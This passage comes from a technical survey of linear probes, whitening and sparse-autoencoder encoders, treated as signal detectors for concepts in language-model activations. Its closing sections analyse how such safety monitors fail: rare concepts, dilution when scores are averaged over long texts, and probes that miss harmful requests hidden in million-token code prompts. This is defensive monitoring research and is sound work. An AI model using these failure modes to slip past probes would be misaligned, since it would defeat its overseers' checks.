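Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) provide evidence on how much these errors matter in language models. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, they trained probes to separate factual answers from hallucinated ones, using last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took pre-written answers from three datasets. The results below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

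| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | 0.952 |
| The same logistic regression after full whitening | 0.790 |

LDA with shrinkage closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference and logistic regression. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent need for complex probes reflects the difficulty of estimating a large covariance matrix. But the mean difference and logistic regression are both linear probes, so the 73% reflects the value of a usable covariance estimate and isn't direct evidence about nonlinear probes. In their separate test of nonlinearity, a small neural network came within 0.002 of logistic regression in every combination, so there was no nonlinear advantage to explain on this task.

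Full whitening did worse than using no covariance at all, which is unsurprising given the sizes of the datasets. The models have 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions, and the three datasets provided about 3,300, 4,700 and 16,000 texts per training run. For the first two, the number of texts was close to the number of dimensions, which is when inverting the covariance matrix is least reliable.

Bhandari and colleagues tested the covariance explanation with far more data. They had three smaller models answer trivia questions, appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained probes to detect whether that word was right. They paired both correct and incorrect answers with each word equally often, so a probe could not predict the label from the answer or the word alone. They compared LDA with a neural network that had three hidden layers.

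| Model | LDA, 20,000 examples | LDA, all examples | LDA, all examples, tuned shrinkage | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | – | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.759 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.732 |

The full training sets had 643,000 examples for Gemma and 1.22 million for each of the others. Using all of them closed 41% of the gap to the neural network for Llama and 25% for Qwen. With that much data, shrinkage made almost no difference, and the Ledoit-Wolf formula gave an α below 0.0001. The correlations between neurons were still important. When Bhandari and colleagues shrank them to zero, the AUROC on validation data fell from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65.

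More data probably helped more by improving the estimate of the mean difference, Δ, than by improving the estimate of the covariance, S. For Llama, estimating S from 20,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions keeps 85% of the signal-to-noise ratio by the Reed-Mallett-Brennan rule. That loss alone would lower the AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.60. But the signal is weak, with a d-prime of about 0.4, so in whitened coordinates the sampling error in Δ is about twice as long as Δ itself. Together, the two errors should reduce the AUROC to about 0.55, close to the 0.557 that Bhandari and colleagues measured.

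Their million examples are also not fully independent, because they come from 20,000 questions, with roughly 60 examples per question. The tuned shrinkage is therefore better evidence than the Ledoit-Wolf result, since Bhandari and colleagues chose its strength on a separate set of questions. It still improved the test AUROC by at most 0.007.

The design of the task might explain the neural network's lead here, since covariance error does not. Whether the appended word is right depends on the combination of two facts, which word was appended and whether the answer is correct. If a layer represented each fact along its own direction and nothing else, the two classes would have identical means and every linear probe would be at chance, however much data it had. A neural network could combine the two facts, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may do this. Their result is therefore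 compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, whose probes only had to read a single fact.

### Shortcuts along strong directions

Whitening can also change which concept a probe relies on. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from logistic regression on examples that a flat boundary can separate. As the ridge penalty approaches zero, the weights approach the direction of the max-margin classifier, which is the shortest w that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Write λ_j for the variance along principal direction j, and v_j for the probe's weight on that direction when one unit is one standard deviation. Then

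|w|² = v_1²/λ_1 + v_2²/λ_2 + …

For the same spread in the probe's output, a direction with a variance of 25 adds only one twenty-fifth as much to the squared length of the weight vector w as a direction with a variance of 1. The shortest w therefore favours high-variance directions, even when a lower-variance direction separates the classes more reliably. An ordinary ridge penalty has the same effect because it also penalises |w|². Whitening removes this bias by making all the variances equal.

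Their synthetic test has 1,000 training examples, a core feature that follows the label closely, and a shortcut feature that is five times as strong. The shortcut matches the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The rest of each vector is noise. Without whitening, logistic regression uses the shortcut for most examples and fits the exceptions by memorising their noise. With whitening, it is almost perfectly accurate on the test examples as long as there are fewer noise dimensions than examples. When there are more, it is still much more accurate than it is without whitening.

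Those results use the later Ledoit-Wolf method. Whitening with the raw covariance estimate fails when there are about as many dimensions as examples, because the smallest eigenvalues are then near zero, as the Marchenko-Pastur range predicts. Holstege and colleagues derive a formula for the case with more dimensions than examples. With two noise dimensions per example, it gives the noise in the test score a standard deviation of 0.1, while the core feature moves the score by about 0.97 in either direction. With 1.01 noise dimensions per example, the standard deviation rises to about 0.99. When dimensions outnumber examples by a wider margin, the nonzero eigenvalues move away from zero again, and whitening works again.

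The benefit of whitening varied on real data. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a shortcut. Whitening the last layer of an image model raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. Rescaling each neuron separately, without removing correlations, lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also helped significantly with hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, a language model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is the presence of a negation word. Whitening made the MultiNLI probe rely on lower-variance directions but did not significantly change its accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and may be needed for the task.

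Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) reach a much less favourable conclusion in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. They prove that a network with a fully connected, randomly initialised first layer can learn from its inputs only through the inner products between examples. If there are no more examples than dimensions, whitening makes all the examples orthogonal and equally long, so the inner products no longer indicate which examples are similar. When they whitened the training and test images together in this case, their models did no better than chance. The theory predicts little harm when examples greatly outnumber dimensions, but in one experiment with small networks, a 20% performance gap remained even with ten times as many examples as dimensions.

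When a linear probe has more training examples than dimensions, whitening changes its predictions only if training stops early or includes a penalty. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, so stopping early favours them, as a ridge penalty does. Wadia and colleagues consider this preference useful because high-variance directions often contain the signal and low-variance ones the noise, while Holstege and colleagues consider it a bias toward shortcuts. Which view is right depends on whether the wanted concept is stronger or weaker than the concepts that accompany it, which researchers seldom know in advance. Partial whitening is a reasonable compromise. Wadia and colleagues found that a regularised version of a training method closely related to whitening sometimes generalised better than ordinary gradient descent.

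### When the mix of concepts changes

A whitened probe relies on the interference being the same in use as it was in training. In the earlier example with a noise correlation of 0.8, whitening raised d-prime from 1 to 1.67 by using the second entry to predict the first entry's noise. If the correlation disappears after training, the second entry only adds noise, and d-prime falls to 0.78. If the correlation reverses to -0.8, d-prime falls to 0.59. The plain filter's d-prime is 1 in every case. Whitening is better in this example as long as the correlation stays above 0.4.

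Whitening can also make a probe less reliable when a text contains a concept absent from the training texts, because it gives large weights to directions that had little noise in training, and the new concept may lie along one of them. With noise variances of 4 and 0.25 and a signal of (1, 1), the whitened weights were (0.25, 4). A new concept that adds 1 to the second entry raises the whitened score 94% as much as the signal does, compared with 50% for the plain filter. Besson calls the radar equivalent a "surprise interference".

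Other changes favour whitening, as in the earlier example of concepts A and B, which often occur together in training but may separate later. Bhandari and colleagues found mixed transfer results, as one would expect if both kinds of change occur. They applied probes trained on one trivia dataset to two others. LDA did better than the mean difference in all four tests on Gemma and Llama, but worse in both tests on Qwen, where it scored 0.643 against 0.671 and 0.595 against 0.672. On the second dataset, the models more often asked for clarification instead of answering, which was labelled as an error, so a probe could score well there partly by detecting such requests.

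Neither method works if Δ itself changes. Lee and colleagues found that the mean differences from their three datasets were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.12. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B, the mean difference from ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself. Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to different types of hallucination, because two halves of one dataset, split by topic, had a cosine of 0.85. But the two halves also shared a format, so format could also explain the differences between datasets.

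If Δ still holds and only the interference has changed, a researcher can re-estimate the covariance from new, unlabelled texts, much as a radar system keeps updating its estimate of the interference around it. Some of the new texts may contain the concept, but this does little harm if the concept is rare. In the example of the misjudged direction, the 20-degree error would grow to only 23 degrees if the concept were present in 1% of texts instead of half. The new sample still needs at least twice as many independent vectors as the layer has dimensions, or the estimate needs substantial loading.

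## Which of these detectors is a sparse autoencoder's encoder?

Unlike a linear probe, the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes thousands of readouts at once and is trained without labels. Each latent has its own readout vector w_i, and the type of detector it implements depends on whether the encoder shares its weights with the decoder. If the weights are shared, the encoder is a bank of matched filters with thresholds. If the weights are separate, training pushes each readout toward an MMSE readout for the inputs on which its latent is active. In both cases the weights are the same for every input, whereas the best radio receivers adjust to the signals that are present.

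### Inner products, thresholds and selection

For each latent i, a standard encoder computes the score

s_i = w_i·(h − c) + b_i

where c is a learned offset and b_i a learned bias. A nonlinearity then sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the latent values f_i. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as ĥ = c + f_1 d_1 + … + f_M d_M, where d_i is the decoder direction of latent i, with length 1. SAE designs differ mainly in the nonlinearity.

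| Nonlinearity | Latent i is active when | Its value is then |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | s_i is above 0 | s_i |
| JumpReLU | s_i is above a learned threshold | s_i |
| TopK | s_i is among the largest scores on this input, for example the top 32 | s_i, if positive |

As in the toy model, the negative bias that suppresses weak interference also lowers every reading. Many ReLU SAEs are also trained with a penalty on the sum of the latent values, which lowers the readings further. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) re-fitted the values of such an SAE, trained on a toy network with known concepts, while keeping the same latents active. This raised the values by 22.5%, but barely changed those of a TopK SAE. Low readings matter when measuring a concept's strength, but much less for a monitor that only ranks inputs.

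TopK has a threshold that changes with the input. With 200 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions, matched filters with a fixed threshold reported thousands of absent concepts, and TopK caps that number. But it also makes each latent's output depend on the other latents' scores, so a concept can have the same score in two texts and go unreported in the one that contains more strong concepts. A monitor built on a TopK SAE should therefore use the scores from before the TopK selection.

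A sparse autoencoder's encoder is the bank of matched filters from Elhage and colleagues' toy model if each encoder weight vector w_i equals the corresponding decoder vector d_i. Most current sparse autoencoders don't impose this constraint.

### What separate encoder weights learn

In the two-dimensional layer from the beginning, "written in French" has the direction (1, 0), "mentions a dog" (0.6, 0.8) and "about music" (−0.6, 0.8). A tied encoder for French needs a bias of −0.6 to stay silent on a text that only mentions dogs. An untied encoder can use the readout (1, −0.75), which cancels the dog direction, and needs no bias. Without noise, the latent for French has these values after the ReLU:

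| Text | Tied, bias −0.6 | Untied, no bias |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.4 | 1 |
| French, mentions a dog | 1 | 1 |
| English, mentions a dog | 0 | 0 |
| English, full of dogs (strength 2) | 0.6 | 0 |
| English, about music | 0 | 0 |
| French, about music | 0 | 0 |

The readout (1, −0.75) is not a true decorrelator, because it responds to music with −1.2. But the ReLU turns negative scores into zeros, so that response does harm only when the text is also in French. A decorrelator's response to every other concept must be exactly zero, but a readout in a ReLU encoder only needs a response of zero or less. If it meets that condition and there is no noise, the latent never raises a false alarm, whatever else is active. Other concepts can still hide the one it reads, as music hides French in the last row.

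Such a readout exists for concept i unless a_i is a positively weighted sum of other feature directions. None exists for "mentions a dog", because its direction equals 1.2 times the French direction plus the music direction.

Does training lead to readouts like these? For a ReLU SAE, the loss is |h − ĥ|² plus λ times the sum of the latent values. Define

t_i = d_i·(h − c − [sum over all j ≠ i of f_j d_j])

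t_i is the output of the matched filter d_i after the contributions of all the other latents are subtracted. Setting the gradient with respect to w_i and b_i to zero gives a least-squares regression, in which s_i must be the best linear prediction of t_i − λ/2 over the inputs on which latent i is active.

Each readout thus learns to predict, in one step, what interference cancellation would have produced. If the other latents are accurate, d_i equals a_i, the noise is white, and the strengths vary independently on those inputs, the solution points along

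w_i = C_i⁻¹a_i

where C_i is the covariance of the activation vectors on which latent i is active. This is the MMSE readout, fitted to a restricted set of inputs. It decorrelates only partially, because it balances interference against noise and has too few dimensions to cancel every other concept. Papers on SAEs rarely use these terms, but the result follows directly from the loss.

Madhow and Honig's receiver solves the same regression using bits known in advance. An SAE has no known bits and relies on the readings of its other latents, much like a receiver that adapts to its own decisions. Errors in those readings distort the weights. An inactive latent also gets no gradient from this loss, so its readout learns from hits and false alarms but not from misses.

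### The angle between encoder and decoder

In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the encoder vector w_i is a filter and the decoder direction d_i is its pattern. The angle θ between them indicates how far the encoder has turned away from the matched filter. In white noise, the readout's signal-to-noise ratio is cos²θ times the matched filter's, so the French readout (1, −0.75), at 37 degrees, loses 36%.

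If M concepts have random directions in n dimensions and vary equally in strength, and there is no noise, this angle θ satisfies cos²θ = 1 − n/M on average for the best linear readout. With two concepts per dimension, the angle is 45 degrees. With 16,384 concepts in 2,304 dimensions, it is 22 degrees, and for perfectly evenly spread directions it is zero. An angle larger than the random-direction value in a trained SAE suggests uneven interference, for example from a few strong concepts or from near neighbours. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found a link between the angle and crowded directions.

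Decoder directions can lie very close together. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, compared the largest overlap in published SAE decoders with √(20 ln M / n). Some set of M directions in n dimensions can keep all its overlaps below this level, which is 0.29 for 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions. The largest overlap in a published decoder was often above the level for its size. They count this as a defect, but related concepts may really have similar directions in the network, in which case the encoder has to separate them.

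A large angle does not by itself mean a latent is bad. Garg and colleagues showed that readouts only need to be nearly orthogonal to the other concepts' directions, and in their construction each readout is almost perpendicular to the direction it reads. The response matrix, with entries w_i·d_j, is the more direct check, since Shi and colleagues identify it as what governs a linear readout. A latent with a large angle is a decorrelator if its responses to the other directions are small, but if they are large, it is either badly trained or reading something other than what its decoder direction suggests.

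A latent's decoder direction can match a concept even when its encoder fails to detect that concept. Researchers often count a concept as found when some decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign. Bal checked whether the matched latents respond to their concepts, using a toy network that represents 22 concepts in 8 dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never became active when their concept was present, and in a degraded one, 17 of 22 never did. Some of these had a cosine of nearly 1. One cause is that the network represents some pairs of concepts with opposite directions. A latent for one concept in a pair matches the other perfectly apart from the sign, but its encoder gives that other concept a negative score. The latent can still be used to steer the concept it fails to detect. In a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, Bal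 found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the 7 latents also never became active when its concept was present.

### One pass and the amortization gap

Both encoders above failed on the French text about music, but no other detector does much better in that layer, because "mentions a dog" at strength 0.83 and "about music" at 0.17 would produce the same activation vector. A fair test of the encoder needs a layer in which h determines the strengths. The layer with three directions at 120 degrees meets this condition if at most two concepts are active and no strength is negative.

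In that layer, a tied ReLU encoder gives an exact reading of any concept that is active alone. When concepts 1 and 2 are both active, reading concept 1 exactly requires the readout (1, 0.58), which is orthogonal to a_2. When concepts 1 and 3 are both active, it requires (1, −0.58), so no fixed readout is exact for both pairs.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this happens in every layer with more concepts than dimensions. Their proof extends the rank limit on decorrelators to encoders with a ReLU:

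1. When only concept j is active, every other latent must be zero, so w_i·a_j can be at most zero.
2. When concepts i and j are both active, latent i must equal x_i. Its score is x_i + x_j (w_i·a_j), so w_i·a_j has to be exactly zero.
3. Applying this to every pair makes the response matrix the identity, which has rank M. But the matrix has rank n at most.

The second step also works for TopK, because the values of the selected latents are still linear in h.

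Statisticians call a method amortized when it learns one function for all inputs instead of solving the problem separately for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortized solution to a sparse inference problem. The accuracy lost through amortization is called the amortization gap. The theorem shows that this gap is never zero, but it gives little information about the gap's size because it requires exact readings for every possible pair of concepts. O'Neill and colleagues point out that a one-pass encoder can still be accurate on most inputs from a given distribution.

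In one experiment, they trained encoders directly on the true strengths of 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, with 3 concepts active. An encoder with a wide hidden layer reached a correlation with the true strengths about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder's. In GPT-2 Small, they scored how well a short description of each latent predicts when that latent is active. The median was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for a standard SAE. An iterative encoder also scored about 0.6, though they had not tuned it for the task. An encoder to which the theorem does not apply therefore does not necessarily have more interpretable latents.

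### Interference cancellation as an encoder

Two algorithms from sparse coding can close the gap by repeating the encoder's step, and both are forms of interference cancellation.

Matching pursuit starts with the residual r = h. It applies all the matched filters to r, picks the concept i with the highest score, adds that score to the concept's estimated strength, subtracts the same amount of a_i from r, and repeats. This is successive interference cancellation, starting with the strongest signal. Unlike a radio receiver, which subtracts a decided bit at a known amplitude, matching pursuit has to estimate the strength from the score, which still contains interference from concepts not yet picked. A variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, re-estimates the strengths of all the chosen concepts after each pick by decorrelating those concepts from one another.

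Iterative thresholding updates all the estimates at once:

x̂_i ← threshold( x̂_i + η a_i·(h − Ax̂) )

With a step size η of 1, the expression in brackets equals a_i·h − [sum over all j ≠ i of (a_i·a_j) x̂_j]. This is the matched filter's output minus the estimated interference from every other concept, so iterative thresholding is parallel interference cancellation. When many concepts overlap, a step size of 1 overshoots, so η must be smaller. The threshold can subtract a constant, as a ReLU with a negative bias does, or keep only the largest values, as TopK does.

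In the earlier layer with directions at 120 degrees, if concept 1 has strength 1 and concept 2 has strength 0.4, both algorithms produce the same sequence of estimates when iterative thresholding uses η = 1 and a plain ReLU.

| Round | Estimate of x_1 | Estimate of x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.375 |
| True value | 1 | 0.4 |

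The first round of iterative thresholding is a tied SAE encoder. It misses the weaker concept completely, but one subtraction is enough to make that concept detectable.

The learned version of iterative thresholding is called LISTA, and Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed it in 2010. Collecting terms in the update gives

x̂ ← threshold(Bh + Qx̂)

where B = ηAᵀ is the bank of matched filters and Q = I − ηG does the cancellation. LISTA runs a fixed number of rounds and learns B, Q and the thresholds from data. Starting from x̂ = 0, its first round is threshold(Bh), which is an untied SAE encoder. Vompa makes the same comparison, describing a ReLU encoder as LISTA without the refinement and a TopK encoder as a learned hard-thresholding step. A learned Q is large, because it has an entry for every pair of latents. An SAE with 16,384 latents would need 268 million of them.

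As in radio, cancellation carries an early mistake over into later rounds. For the French text about music, matching pursuit picks "mentions a dog" first because it scores 0.88, while the two concepts actually present score 0.4 each. A joint detector restricted to strengths of 0 or 1 would get this text right.

### MP-SAE and IHT-SAE

Two recent SAEs build these algorithms into the encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces MP-SAE, which runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps. It uses the decoder directions as matched filters and trains them through all of the steps. On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more of the variance in the activations than standard SAEs did with the same number of active latents. Extra steps at test time never increase its error, whereas a TopK SAE's error can increase if it keeps more latents than in training.

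The directions that MP-SAE learns overlap more overall than those of a standard SAE, but the ones it selects for the same input overlap less. Cancellation should allow this, because a receiver that subtracts as it goes can handle concepts with similar directions if they are seldom active together, while a one-pass encoder has to keep each concept apart from all the others. Costa and colleagues present MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical concepts, not as a better SAE in general. They warn that greedy selection does not always find the best combination and may be fragile in heavy noise.

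Vompa's IHT-SAE (2026) uses parallel cancellation. It starts from the output of a TopK encoder, computes the residual, and applies the decoder directions to it as matched filters. It then scales the result by a learned step size, adds it to the latent values, and again keeps only the largest. It uses the decoder directions for cancellation, so it doesn't need LISTA's large matrix. Vompa compared it with MP-SAE on CLIP, an image model, and on the language model Qwen3-4B, both with 32 active latents. The added loss is the increase in the model's own prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the original activations.

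| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, variance explained | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 rounds | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

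On CLIP, matching pursuit and parallel cancellation both help, and most of the gain comes in the first four rounds. On Qwen3-4B, the variance explained barely changes, but matching pursuit cuts the added loss by more than half, while 8 or 16 rounds of parallel cancellation increase it. Vompa attributes the difference to the strengths of the latents. In the language model, a few latents are extremely strong and the strengths of the rest fall off steeply, which suits an encoder that removes the strongest first.

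This is the near-far problem again. The uneven strengths may also be why variance explained is a poor guide here. If a few huge activations account for nearly all the variance, an SAE can explain 0.9989 of it and still get the weaker concepts wrong.

Each SAE in this comparison learned its own directions, so the gains may come partly from better directions and not only better inference. Vompa also trained the SAEs on only about 10 million activation vectors, which for Qwen3-4B came from simple children's stories. Neither measure tests whether a latent detects a particular concept.

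### Whitening the activations first

Whitening the activations can also improve the encoder, without extra rounds. A tied encoder is a bank of matched filters, so on whitened activations it becomes a bank of MMSE readouts. The Matched Filter SAE of Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues builds on this idea.

Whitening adds nothing in principle to an untied encoder, because the encoder's weights could absorb the whitening matrix, so any benefit has to come from easier training. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents. They whitened the activations before the encoder and reversed the whitening after the decoder, so the reconstruction error was still measured on the original activations. The table gives averages over all their settings.

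| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best single latent for a concept | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one class without harming others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The first row is the closest to a detection test, and whitening improves both kinds of SAE there by about 5.5 percentage points. Whitening significantly improves only ReLU SAEs on the two removal tests, and they still score below TopK SAEs without whitening. Whitening seems to fix a weakness in ReLU SAE training that TopK SAEs largely avoid.

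Variance explained falls because whitening gives every direction equal weight, including directions that contain mostly noise. Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that their SAEs use latents to represent these noisy directions.

### Unfamiliar combinations of concepts

Because C_i depends on which concepts accompany concept i in training, training does not push an encoder to cancel interference from combinations absent from the training data. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on synthetic data. With three concepts, for example, the training set would pair concept 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, while the test set would pair 1 with 3. The task was to detect whether concept 1's strength exceeded 0.5. They compared SAEs with FISTA, a faster version of iterative thresholding that solves each input from scratch.

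Given the true feature directions, FISTA led to about 97% accuracy on the new combinations for every number of concepts from 50 to 10,000, so the layer contained enough information. The SAEs did much worse, and more training data did not help. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, an iterative method learned its own directions from 1,000 examples and recovered the strengths almost perfectly, while the SAEs still did worse.

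When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's decoder directions and replaced its one-pass encoder with FISTA, recovery hardly improved, because the directions were wrong and no inference method could make up for that. Cancellation in particular depends on accurate directions. If an estimated direction is more than 60 degrees off, subtracting the concept at its correct strength adds more power than it removes.

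This result narrows the claim of O'Neill and colleagues but does not refute it. An SAE learns its directions from its own encoder's readings, so a poor encoder can produce poor directions during training, and replacing the encoder afterwards does not fix them. The method that used iterative inference throughout training supports this explanation. It learned good directions with up to 500 concepts and reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, against 83% for a linear probe. But with 5,000 concepts, its directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, so better inference alone is not enough at scale.

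On real activations the differences are small. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, probes averaged 95.8% accuracy on the iterative method's latents, 94.6% on a TopK SAE's latents, and 95.6% on the raw activations. These tests used only familiar combinations of concepts. The failure on new combinations has been shown only on synthetic data, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

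### Near-random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that the usual tests mostly do not reveal when an SAE's directions are wrong. They first trained four kinds of SAE on synthetic activations with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time and some far more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

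They then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay within 37 degrees of a random starting point.

| Test | Fully trained | Near-random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent for a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

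A "near-random" direction can still move substantially toward a target during training. A direction 37 degrees from its start can have a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that start. In white noise, a matched filter along that direction would achieve 60% of the best possible d-prime. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58, so learned directions matter for reconstruction.

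These SAEs had fully trained encoders, which do the detecting and can learn good readouts for a concept even if the corresponding decoder direction is poor. A separate test froze the encoder at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. Only about 30% of its latents then had an interpretability score above 0.7, which suggests that trained readouts do detect something real. Yet on the single-latent test, the SAE with the frozen encoder scored 0.65, against 0.70 for a fully trained SAE with the same number of active latents. Among 73,728 random readouts, some correlate with almost any concept by chance. The 0.05 gap between the two SAEs is about as large as the improvement that Sarawatula and Klindt obtained from whitening.

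## How reliable can a monitor for one concept be?

A monitor's errors depend on its readout vector, how strongly the concept appears, how common the concept is, how long the text is, and how many other concepts are active. The additive model gives the size of each effect, and several groups have measured how real monitors perform.

### Weak concepts

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, random feature directions and 50 other concepts active at strength 1, the interference in a matched filter has a standard deviation of √(50/4,096), or 0.11. A concept with strength 1 has a d-prime of about 9, so interference hardly matters. At strength 0.2, d-prime is only 1.8. The AUROC is still 0.90, but the monitor detects just 30% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 10% at a rate of 0.1%.

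D-prime is proportional to the concept's strength, so testing a monitor on blatant examples gives little assurance that it will detect faint ones. For example, a monitor for French that never misses a French novel may still miss a few words of French in an English novel.

The variance of the interference also grows with the square of each other concept's strength. If one of the 50 has strength 20, the d-prime of a concept with strength 1 falls from 9 to 3, which is the near-far problem again. A fixed readout can recover most of that loss only if the same concept is the strong one in every text.

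### Rare concepts

A monitor with a d-prime of 3 has an AUROC of 0.98. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it catches 46% of the texts that contain the concept. If one text in 10,000 contains the concept, then among a million texts the monitor catches 46 of the 100 positives and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 4% of its alarms are correct.

A better readout barely changes the percentage of alarms that are correct if the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%. Even a monitor that missed nothing would raise 100 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Raising that percentage substantially requires a higher threshold, which also lowers the hit rate. The table shows the hit rate when the threshold is set so that half of all alarms are correct.

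| d-prime | AUROC | Hit rate when half the alarms are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.983 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 89% |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 99% |

For a concept this rare, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.98 is nearly useless, while one with an AUROC of 0.9998 is good. Few published tests are large enough to distinguish the two. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester must run the monitor on about 30,000 texts without the concept and get no false alarms.

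The table also assumes that the scores are Gaussian in the tail, about four standard deviations above the mean. This assumption is poor when one or two strong concepts cause most of the interference, so the false-alarm rate of a monitor for a rare concept should be measured directly.

### Averaging over a text

A monitor gets a separate score for every token in a text. Averaging them seems an easy way to reduce the errors. If a concept has strength x throughout a text of T tokens, the average score has

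d-prime = x / √(v_persistent + v_changing/T)

where v_changing is the variance of whatever varies independently from token to token, and v_persistent is the variance of the interference that stays the same throughout the text. Averaging shrinks only the changing part. A text about medieval law remains about medieval law, and if that concept overlaps with the monitored one, every token's score contains the same error.

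The next table shows the formula's results for the concept with strength 0.2 when different numbers of the 50 other concepts persist through the text. New concepts replace the rest at each token.

| Persistent concepts | d-prime, 1 token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 18 | 57 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

With ten persistent concepts, nearly all the benefit of averaging comes from the first hundred tokens. To measure the persistent interference, a researcher can take texts without the concept, average each text's scores over more and more tokens, and find the level at which the variance between texts stops falling. A probe trained on averaged activation vectors can also learn to cancel some of this interference, because averaging removes most of the changing noise from the training data and leaves the persistent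 interference to dominate the covariance.

Averaging also dilutes the signal when the concept appears in only a few tokens. Ten relevant tokens in a text of 10,000 contribute only one-thousandth of their strength to the average. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but the longer the text, the more likely it is that noise alone will push a token over the threshold. If the noise is independent across tokens, a threshold of 3.7 standard deviations gives a 100-token text a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a text of 900,000 tokens, about 90 would exceed that threshold by chance, and keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% would require a threshold of 5.6 standard deviations.

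Google DeepMind ran into both problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and set all the thresholds on short prompts. The tests included prompts of close to a million tokens, mostly program code. Some of these had a harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last block of code.

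| Probe | How it combines tokens | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Misses on long attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | Average with learned weights | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear | Highest value of a running average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention, scored by maximum | Highest token for each set of weights | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Attention, rolling window | Highest average over 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
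| Attention, trained on long prompts | Average with learned weights | 1.2% | 1.3% |

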